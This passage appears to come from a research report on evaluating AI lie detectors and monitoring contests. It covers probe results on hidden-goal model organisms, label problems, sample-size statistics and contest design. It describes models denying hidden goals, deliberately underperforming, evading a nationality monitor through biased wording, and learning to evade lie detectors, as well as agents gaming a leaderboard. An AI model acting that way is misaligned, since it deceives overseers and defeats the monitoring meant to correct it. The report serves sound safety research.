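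The results of Hollinsworth and colleagues differ most clearly from those of Cooney and colleagues on the seven types of model organism that both teams tested. The Did-You-Lie probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 on them, and the new probe had 0.94. To find out why, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained simpler, single-layer probes on the FIBS data. Their medians ranged from 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. The new probe's more flexible design therefore accounts for about half of the gap when compared with the best single-layer probe, and for all of it when compared with the worst.

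The other differences, including the training data, the questions and the choice of honest examples, together account for at most 0.11 of the gap. The researchers did not separate the effects of these differences. They also tested only model organisms built on Qwen 3.6, while Cooney and colleagues averaged over two versions of Qwen. They picked the best single layer using the test data, so that layer's score is probably a little too high.

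The AUROC of 0.94, which comes from transcripts that still contained the model's reasoning, also overstates how dependable the probes are. Without the reasoning, and with an eighth organism added, the median AUROC was 0.91, and at a false positive rate of 2% the probe caught only 40% of the lies on the median organism. Reading the probability that the model would admit to lying gave the same median AUROC. The new results show that these models carry information about their hidden goals that earlier probes missed, but they do not yet support confident claims about whether any single denial is a lie.

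One organism, the model that underperforms in maths, remained hard to classify, and the probe's AUROC on it was 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that this model does not really believe it has a hidden goal when nobody has given it a maths problem. As support, they note that a different method of reading its activations also did worst on this organism, and that the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93 when the transcript included an earlier example of the model underperforming. But that example also adds evidence of the behaviour to the transcript, which may make the lie easier to detect. Researchers who explain a detector's failures by doubting the labels should apply the same doubt to the labels it gets right.

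### Probes that point the wrong way

After Aletheia's Quest, EleutherAI ran five finished linear probes on its battery of 28 datasets. The battery covers factual lies, denials of knowledge, kept secrets, deliberate underperformance and agents that conceal what they did. Each probe did very well on some datasets, but on at least one it scored lies significantly lower than honest statements.

Some of these reversals could be chance. A probe with no ability, tested on 28 datasets at the usual 5% level, has about an even chance of at least one significant reversal. If none of the five probes had any ability, the chance that all five would show one is about one in thirty, and it is lower for these probes because they clearly had some.

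An AUROC well under 0.5 on new data means that the probe has found a real feature whose relation to lying has changed, or that the labels are reversed. Overfitting to noise cannot produce such a reversal. If a team fits a probe to accidents of the leaderboard data, new data will lack those accidents, and the part of the score that depended on them will fall to chance but no lower.

Suppose a probe responds to contradicting the user. It scores well on data where models lie by denying users' true statements. On data where users make false claims, honest replies contradict the user and flattering ones agree, so the same probe scores the honest replies as more deceptive. More examples from the first dataset would make the probe more precise but would not correct this error.

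To guard against such failures, EleutherAI's final contest entry used its one probe only on certain transcripts. That may have been prudent, but each rule for when to use a probe is another choice that a team can fit to the leaderboard.

### Telling identical replies apart

Black-box judges can also depend on something other than lying. EleutherAI asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions, five times each, and kept 60 that the model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. EleutherAI then paired all 120 questions with the same reply, in which the model apologises and says that it does not know the answer. The reply is therefore false for the first 60 questions and true for the others.

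The reply contains no clue, but three judge models from different families told the two groups apart with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. With 60 questions in each group, the standard error is about 0.05, so even the lowest score is clearly above chance. The differences between the judges may be due to sampling error.

The judges seem to have used their own knowledge as a guide to what the suspect knew. EleutherAI removed the suspect's reply and asked a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, whether it knew the answer to each question. Its response predicted the labels about as well as the judges had. The correctness of its actual answers was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.82. Among questions where the judge's knowledge was the same, nothing else clearly separated true replies from false ones.

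A judge model's knowledge is reasonable evidence of what knowledge an ordinary suspect model has, but it is poor evidence when the suspect has knowledge the judge lacks or has lost knowledge the judge still has. New trivia questions would not reveal this weakness, because the two models' knowledge would overlap on those as well. Testing for it would require a suspect whose knowledge differs from the judge's in a known way.

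Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a test of this kind with probes, using two model organisms that deny having the same hidden goal, only one of which has it. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, and a judge's general knowledge does not help distinguish them. The probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. A second comparison used a single organism trained to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers but not to users on a free plan. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to business customers and 2% of its similar, but arguably true, denials to free users.

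### Disputed labels

EleutherAI objects that the contest's definition of a lie does not require the speaker to intend the listener to believe it, although most people would require this. In one Liars' Bench example, the reply correctly places Ankara in Turkey, announces that a deceptive answer will follow, and then places it in Luxembourg. The benchmark counts this as a lie even though the reply gives the reader the correct location, and a sarcastic remark about the weather would also count.

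The definition also excludes misleading omissions, such as when an agent leaves a failed test out of a long report. EleutherAI expects such omissions to become more important as agents take on longer tasks. Hollinsworth and colleagues exclude them, along with misleading true statements, because it is easier to establish that a model made a false statement than that it meant to deceive.

Smith and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a detector is needed most for a model that deceives strategically and might try to defeat ordinary behavioural tests. Developers can use those tests to find and correct many other harmful habits, such as flattery. They distinguish a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it outside from a poker player who bluffs because of what an opponent will believe. To tell such cases apart, researchers have to change what the target believes and see whether the behaviour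 changes too.

One of their examples is a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this or only acquired a habit of harsher wording. A detector of strategic deception should flag the summaries only if the model planned this, but they look the same either way.

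A detector's score can fall on a new dataset simply because that dataset defines deception differently. Suppose researchers train a detector on data where every false statement counts as a lie, then test it on data where only strategic deception counts. Its score would fall even if it had not overfitted and the models behaved the same way in both datasets.

### Lies that nobody can label

Even the narrower definition requires evidence that the model believed the opposite of what it said. Cooney and colleagues point out that this makes evaluation circular, because showing that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only label lies that some method can already detect.

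The resulting bias could be large. Suppose that 60 of 100 lies leave traces in the model's written reasoning and 40 do not, and that a detector catches 90% of the lies with traces and 20% of the others. If the test set includes only the 60 verified lies, the measured catch rate is 90%, but the true rate is 62%. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept hidden-goal lies only if they were visible in the reasoning, so their results on the seven shared types of organism may have the same bias.

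Researchers can partly get around this by looking for evidence of the belief outside the lie. Cooney and colleagues gave their gender organisms tasks such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The organisms acted on their hidden belief in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for the other. A rate of 100% was unlikely because the tasks did not strictly require the belief. These results show that the belief affects more than the denial, but they do not show that it was active during each denial.

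Asking the model directly is less reliable. Llama 3.3 70B, the base for many earlier organisms, falsely confessed to hidden goals or similar faults on 4 of 22 questions before anyone had trained it to have any. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided self-reports in their test on politically sensitive topics, where Chinese models often repeat their government's position. They had a judge model from another developer rate how deceptive each answer was, and kept only answers rated above 90 or below 10 out of 100. The probes scored at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. Leaving out the unclear cases makes the labels more reliable but the test easier than real use.

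### A design that separates the causes

Scoring frozen entries on both unused data from the leaderboard's source and data from new sources separates the effect of adaptation from that of distribution shift. A second set of labels would show how much of any drop in score comes from the labels.

| Comparison for a frozen detector | What differs | What a fall would estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard data and unused data from the same source | Whether contestants had received scores on the statements | The adaptivity gap |
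| Unused data from the same source and data from new sources | The models, settings or kinds of lie | The effect of distribution shift |
| One set of statements under two sets of labels | The evidence for what the model believed | The effect of the labels |

If a detector had an AUROC of 0.97 on the leaderboard, 0.95 on unused data from the same source and 0.87 on new sources, the estimated adaptivity gap would be two points and the effect of the shift eight. With only the first and last scores, as in the Deepfake Detection Challenge and Aletheia's Quest, nobody could tell how much of the ten-point fall came from each.

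The adaptivity gap is usually the harder part to measure because it is small. For a detector with 85% accuracy, the difference between scores on 2,400 leaderboard statements and 2,400 unused ones has a standard error of about one point, so a two-point gap would be barely detectable. With 400 statements in each set, the standard error is 2.5 points. Scoring a few untuned detectors helps here too, because if they also lose a point, the unused statements are probably slightly harder by chance, and the organisers can subtract that point from the contestants' losses.

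Even a short contest can use a private set drawn from the same source. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* describes a contest with 337 participants in which organisers gave teams only 24 hours with the unlabelled test data, then scored the best entries on a private set to look for overfitting.

When testing detectors under distribution shift, the number of sources matters more than the number of statements. If a detector's AUROC varies between sources with a standard deviation of 12 points, its average over ten sources has a standard error of nearly four points, however many statements each source supplies. Averages also hide reversals between sources, so organisers should publish the score for each source once the contest has closed.

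Labels also need checking, because the same labelling mistake can affect every dataset. Organisers could determine what a model believes in two ways, for example from its written reasoning and from separate tasks that depend on the belief, and compare a detector's scores under the two sets of labels. They could also add pairs of models that give the same denial when only one is lying, and models trained to make false statements by reflex. A detector that flags the reflexive statements as often as the lies would be recognising false statements, not lies specifically, even if it scored well on the leaderboard.

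## What a contest must do before its winner can monitor real systems

A contest shows which of its entries did best. A developer who wants to use the winner as a monitor also needs to know how often it will raise false alarms and miss lies at a given threshold and in a given setting. An organiser can measure both rates through a series of steps. Their order matters because an early mistake, such as choosing the threshold after seeing the results, makes every later measurement unreliable.

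### State the claim in advance

Before the contest opens, its organisers and the people who may use the winning detector should write down what it has to achieve. They might require it to flag at most 0.1% of honest runs and at least 80% of runs in which the model lies about its work. These rates would apply to coding work by one named model, at a threshold the team has already fixed.

Writing down the claim to be tested in advance, including the metric and threshold, stops organisers from later picking whichever ones make the winner look best. This takes almost no effort, but such a narrow claim covers only the model and kind of work it names.

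The claim must also be clear about whether it applies to single statements or whole runs. Suppose an agent makes 200 honest statements in a run and the detector has a 0.1% chance of flagging each one, independently of the others. The run then has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. At 1% per statement, the chance is 87%.

*What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) describes a February 2026 vote by about 25 researchers on how the field should evaluate deception detectors. Twelve of fifteen voters thought it essential to document how well a method transfers to new data, and one group wanted this to include the method's intended setting. Voters disagreed about whether researchers must state the intended balance between false positives and misses. Seven called this essential, five called it desirable and two wanted neither label. One participant suggested requiring it for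 deployed methods but not for research papers. By that standard, a contest needs a threshold if it selects a monitor but not if it only compares methods.

### How much data a claim needs

If a detector with a false positive rate f judges n independent honest statements, it raises no false alarms with probability (1 − f)^n. For f = 1% and n = 300, that probability is 0.049. An organiser who sees no false alarms in 300 honest statements can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. In general, the test needs

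n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3/f

honest statements. A rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000, and a rate of 0.01% about 30,000. The 200 honest statements behind each score on the leaderboard of Aletheia's Quest could not support a rate below about 1.5%.

Many good detectors would also fail a test with samples this small. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5% would get through 300 honest statements without a false alarm only 22% of the time. With 3,000 statements, the organiser can allow up to 20 false alarms and still support a claim that the rate is at most 1%, and the same detector would pass about 92% of the time.

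Testing several finalists requires even more data. If ten detectors with false-alarm rates just above 1% each take the 300-statement test and make independent errors, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. To keep that chance to 5%, the organiser must require each detector to classify about 530 honest statements without a false alarm, or 5,300 for a rate of 0.1%. Statements from the same scenario also provide less information than independent ones. If 3,000 statements come in groups of ten, and the detector's errors within a group have a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to about 1,070 independent statements.

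Honest statements are fairly easy to collect. If the monitored model rarely lies, the organiser can run the detector on several thousand transcripts of the model's ordinary work and count every alarm as false. Any alarms triggered by real lies will inflate that count, which only makes the test stricter.

Lies take more work to collect, because someone has to produce them and show what the model believed. If a detector misses none, it takes 59 lies to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of them. If it catches 97 out of 100, the result shows only that it catches at least about 92%, at the same confidence.

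### What an alarm is worth when lies are rare

Let π be the share of statements that are lies, t the share of lies that the detector catches and f its false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

If one statement in 10,000 is a lie, a million statements contain 100 lies. A detector with a catch rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 95 of the lies and 9,999 honest statements, so about one alarm in 106 is real. The table gives the share of real alarms for other rates, with the catch rate still at 95%.

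| Lies among all statements | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 49% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.7% | 49% |

Many test sets resemble the top row, where a false positive rate of 1% hardly matters. In the bottom row, even a rate of 0.01% makes half of the alarms false, and an organiser would need about 30,000 honest statements to confirm a rate that low.

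A monitor can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. If a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm in a minute, finding one real lie among 106 alarms takes under two hours. That may be worthwhile for sabotage, though probably not for flattery. The number of alarms people can review limits how many runs they can monitor. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's latest risk assessment, about 50 transcripts a week reach manual review at Anthropic. With no other filter before it, a team that could review 50 alarms a week could monitor about 5,000 honest runs a week at a false positive rate of 1% per run, or 50,000 at 0.1%.

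AUROC is not enough to judge whether a detector can monitor real systems, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no monitor would use. Suppose detector A scores 90% of lies above every honest statement and the other 10% below every honest statement. Detector B scores 10% of honest statements above every lie and the other 90% below every lie. Both have an AUROC of 0.90, but detector A can catch 90% of lies without a false alarm, while detector B catches none until it flags 10% of honest statements.

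A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss most scheming runs when few false positives are allowed. *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* reports an AUROC of 0.993 on the data used to tune a monitor and 0.939 on a separate test with coding agents, where half of the examples in each dataset were honest. If the scores of honest and scheming runs followed normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.939 would mean catching about 45% of scheming runs at a false positive rate of 1%, and 18% at a rate of 0.1%. Real scores may be distributed differently, so organisers have to measure the catch rate at the threshold for which a claim is made.

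### Commission test sets from independent makers

Several independent teams should build the test data, because their datasets are less likely to share a shortcut. The transfer failures of earlier detectors show how much performance can depend on a single source of data. A reasonable target for the public leaderboard would be the 10,000 examples that Roelofs and colleagues suggest.

The number of scenario families limits how reliable a contest can show a detector to be. If a detector works on all ten randomly chosen families, the organiser can say with 95% confidence only that it would fail on fewer than 26% of such families. Getting that figure below 10% takes 29 families without a failure, and getting it below 5% takes 59. Even these figures are optimistic, because nobody can draw families at random from everything a deployed model will do.

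Cadenza Labs offered up to $27,000 per team, and at that rate 29 teams would cost about $780,000. Its teams had eleven weeks between the proposal deadline and the data deadline. They also had to hand over any fine-tuned models they used, which would let organisers generate more statements from the same source. An organiser who cannot afford 29 families can still run a useful contest, but should limit the claim to the kinds of lie in the test sets.

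### Limit feedback with a rule and a budget

Contestants should be able to test freely on development data and only sparingly on the public leaderboard. Organisers can use a rule such as the Ladder or the reusable holdout to decide when to show a new score, and cap the total number of submissions. Showing one overall score instead of one for each dataset also reveals less about the test data.

The submission budget has to cover a whole team, including all its linked accounts and agents. With 10,000 public statements and a hundred submissions, a majority vote over random guesses could gain about 2.3 points. A team with eight accounts and a hundred submissions for each could gain about 6.5. Cadenza Labs vetted applicants and let each person join only one team, which makes linked accounts harder to set up.

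A cap is not enough on its own, since the agents that Wen and colleagues studied kept gaming the task under any practical limit. Someone also has to read the leading entries' code and the agents' logs. The cap slows honest teams too, particularly when development data differ from the leaderboard data.

### Freeze the entries, score them once and publish every result

When submissions close, each team should hand in its complete detector, including weights, prompts, random seeds and threshold. The organisers should then record a hash of the files and run each entry once on scenario families that no contestant has seen. This prevents teams from adjusting a detector after seeing its private results or re-running it until it gets a lucky score.

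The main problem with a strict freeze is software failure. If an entry crashes, the organisers can permit a repair, as long as the repaired version gives the same verdicts on the development data. A rehearsal on sample data will catch many of these failures earlier.

Organisers should then publish every entry's public and private scores, including those of teams that would prefer to withdraw. They should also publish each entry's score on unused statements from the leaderboard's source, so that readers can separate adaptation from distribution shift. The same release should include the number of submissions and the results for each private dataset. However, full publication makes the private test sets less useful for later contests.

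### Retest, replicate and set an expiry date

Retesting the winner on data created after the entries were frozen removes the selection bias that remains after a private test. It also rules out a leak of the test data to contestants. On Cadenza Labs' timetable, creating new datasets would take about three months.

A group with no stake in the result should run the retest and check the code that sets the threshold. The threshold error that Cooney and colleagues found in an earlier probe shows how much checking the code can matter. The retest requires staff time and access to the monitored model, which may be hard to get if the model is not public.

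Even a well-tested detector can stop working when the monitored model changes. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute on 2 December 2026, reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening in the institute's tests of new models. A detector's approval should therefore expire when the developer changes the model, its tools or its instructions, and otherwise after a fixed period, the length of which is a matter of judgement.

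An expiry date mainly guards against a falling catch rate. When lies are rare, nearly all alarms are false, so a developer can notice a rising false positive rate by counting alarms, but missed lies leave no such sign. Between retests, the developer can add transcripts with known lies to the monitor's normal workload and check how many it flags.

| Step | Error it controls | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
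|---|---|---|---|
| State the claim in advance | Choosing a metric or threshold to suit the results | The claim covers only one setting | The claim may not match real use |
| Use several independent test sets | Shortcuts and labelling errors peculiar to one source | Up to $27,000 per team on Cadenza Labs' terms | All the makers may share a blind spot |
| Limit feedback | Fitting to the public test data | Slower progress for honest teams | One submission can confirm a shortcut |
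| Freeze entries and score them once | Adjustments and lucky re-runs after the deadline | Strict handling of software failures | The winner's score is still partly luck |
| Publish every score | Selective reporting and an unmeasured adaptivity gap | The private data lose much of their later value | Small gaps may be lost in the noise |
| Retest on later data | Selection bias and leaked test data | About three months and new datasets | New kinds of lie may appear |
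| Replicate | Coding errors and biased testing | Staff time and access to the model | Both groups may use the same faulty labels |
| Set an expiry date | Loss of accuracy as models change | Repeated testing | The detector may fail before the date |

### How existing contests compare

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) strictly freezes entries in its 2026 GenAI Text Challenge, in which some teams build text generators and others build detectors that estimate how likely a passage is to be AI-generated. NIST (2026) requires teams to finish all training and tuning before they submit, and runs their software on its own servers against data they never see. The software must produce identical outputs for identical inputs, so a team cannot benefit from lucky re-runs. NIST announces the maximum number of submissions at the start. It scheduled a five-week rehearsal on sample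 data before two scoring phases between July and October.

Teams may not advertise their standing or claim that NIST endorses their systems. This rule makes sense for any contest that has not tested detectors under working conditions, because buyers may mistake a high rank for proof that a product is safe to rely on.

NIST uses the Brier score along with AUROC. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, which is 0 or 1, so a detector that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25 and a perfect one gets 0. Detectors score better when their probabilities match real frequencies, but those frequencies depend on how common the target is. Suppose a lie detector is well calibrated on data that are half lies, and it gives a statement a 99% probability of being a lie. If only one statement in 10,000 is a lie and nothing else changes, the correct probability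 is about 1%. A good Brier score on balanced data therefore doesn't show that a monitor's probabilities will be right in real use.

Teams in *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, run by Stanford's AI Measurement Science lab, predicted whether AI systems had answered benchmark questions correctly. The competition, which closed to entries on 30 November 2026, scored each submission on a new random draw of up to 1,000 unreleased responses. A team that learns about one draw gains little on the next if draws rarely overlap, but this protection fades when the pool is small and the same responses keep coming back.

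Fresh draws make it harder to compare two versions of an entry. For two detectors with 85% accuracy, the difference between scores on separate draws of 1,000 examples has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If both are scored on the same 1,000 examples and give different answers on 5% of them, the standard error is about 0.7 points. Fresh draws also use a lot of data. EleutherAI's 26 submissions in the first two weeks of Aletheia's Quest would have used 62,400 statements if each had been scored on 2,400 new ones.

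Stanford AIMS adds safeguards that suit contests with AI agents. Teams have up to six named members, and each person may join only one team. The organisers ask teams to disclose any use of coding assistants, bar attempts to recover hidden labels, and review the top entries by hand after a final scoring pass. The ten leading teams must release their code to appear in the final ranking. A lie-detection contest could adopt all of these safeguards, but it would still need to set a threshold and test on new kinds of lie.

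Medical contests have gone further in testing winners on outside data. In the PANDA challenge, 1,290 developers built systems to grade prostate cancer from images of biopsies. Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*, then tested a selection of the algorithms on patients from other sources in the United States and Europe. Agreement with the reference grades, where 1 is perfect, was 0.931 on the contest's own validation data and 0.862 and 0.868 on the outside data. Part of the fall may come from differences between the pathologists who set the reference grades. The result supports outside validation because it showed both that the algorithms still worked well on outside data and that the contest's own data had made them look better.

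A contest on breast cancer screening also compared algorithms with radiologists. Schaffter, Buist and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms*, report that the best algorithm had an AUROC of 0.903 on independent Swedish data. When its threshold was set to catch as many cancers as the radiologists did, it correctly cleared 81.2% of women without cancer, while the radiologists cleared 98.5%. Despite its AUROC, the algorithm therefore raised about twelve times as many false alarms as the radiologists. Organisers of a lie-detection contest could make the same comparison between entries and whatever monitor a developer already uses.

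### Whether to publish the winning detector

Open release, the policy in Aletheia's Quest, lets other researchers repeat the tests, look for shortcuts and find errors that the organisers missed. It also lets a developer without a research team use a good detector, and makes it harder for anyone to sell a weak method by pointing to its high rank.

The case for secrecy is strongest once a detector is in service. People who want to misuse a model could search a published detector for statements it misses without risking an alarm. Monitored models may also adapt to published detectors. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), some models trained against a lie detector learned to evade it. Some participants in the FAR.AI workshop thought there might be reasons to keep certain failure cases private.

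Complete secrecy would leave outsiders dependent on the developer's word. A better compromise is to publish the contest entries and their methods, but let the developer keep the deployed version's weights, prompts and threshold private. An outside group would need full access to that version. The developer would also have to repeat the tests on it, because the contest score doesn't apply to a detector with new weights or a new threshold.

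Researchers need old test sets to study why detectors fail, but once a test set is public, a contest can't use it for another private test. Organisers can publish the sets they have finished with and keep others private for retests. NIST reserves the right never to release its full test set, which protects later evaluations but makes labelling errors harder for outsiders to find.

### Short rounds with disclosure

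EleutherAI proposes a more open contest, in which organisers award prizes about every two weeks and publish the winning methods after each round. Teams could then combine each other's ideas. EleutherAI says it learned more from one short exchange with the rival team SAIN after the contest than in the previous two weeks of mostly isolated work.

The team's scores suggest that two weeks is long enough for a round. By the end of the second week, it had an entry with a mean AUROC of 0.928 on the two leaderboard datasets, and the second half of the contest raised this by less than 0.02, to 0.945. With short rounds, the organisers would also have found the ineligible first-week entry sooner, if they had checked its method before awarding a prize.

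Disclosure would create a statistical problem if every round used the same hidden data. Each published method reflects some of what its team learned from the leaderboard, and the next round's entries would build on what all the teams learned. If 19 teams each submitted 26 sets of random guesses on 2,400 statements and pooled their scores, a majority vote over those guesses could gain about ten points, compared with 2.4 points for one team.

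Organisers can solve this by using new test data in every round. They could then retest the previous winner, unchanged, on the new data and publish how far its score fell. This requires more datasets, and some teams may still hold back their best ideas until the final round if it has the largest prize. For a contest meant to produce a monitor, short rounds are useful for development, but organisers should keep the final private test and the retest separate from them.

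### What outside reviewers ask of monitoring evidence

Contest results are only part of the evidence that a monitor works. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, suggests using measured performance to decide how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful AI agent needs. METR has also reviewed a developer's own evidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low. One of its eight main claims is that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent such harm from misalignment that is known or appears only in certain contexts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the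 models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Their doubt is about sensitivity, which for a lie detector is the catch rate. A lack of alarms is reassuring only if the monitor would have raised one had the behaviour occurred. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers an earlier model, disagrees with Anthropic mainly on this issue and notes that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed some less serious cases. To address this doubt, a developer needs tests on known cases of the behaviour, including cases its own staff did not design.

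Access to the evidence also matters. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The commentary on the report says the company withheld monitoring weaknesses to keep them out of training data. Contest organisers who publish average scores but keep the worst failures private would likewise lead readers to rate a detector too highly.

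Anthropic has since started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. A group that replicates a contest result should likewise have no share in the winning team's prize or product.

Outside evaluators would also examine how a developer uses the monitor. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that these evaluators work inside a company and test whether its monitors cover every internal use of its agents, would detect an agent that had escaped control, and can themselves be trusted. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the next step, in which people examine what a monitor flags, judge whether it is concerning and decide how to respond.

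The success rates at each stage multiply. If a monitor covers 80% of a model's work and catches 95% of the lies there, and reviewers recognise 90% of the lies it flags, the developer finds about 68% of all lies. A contest can measure the 95% catch rate, but the developer has to measure the other two rates in its own operations.
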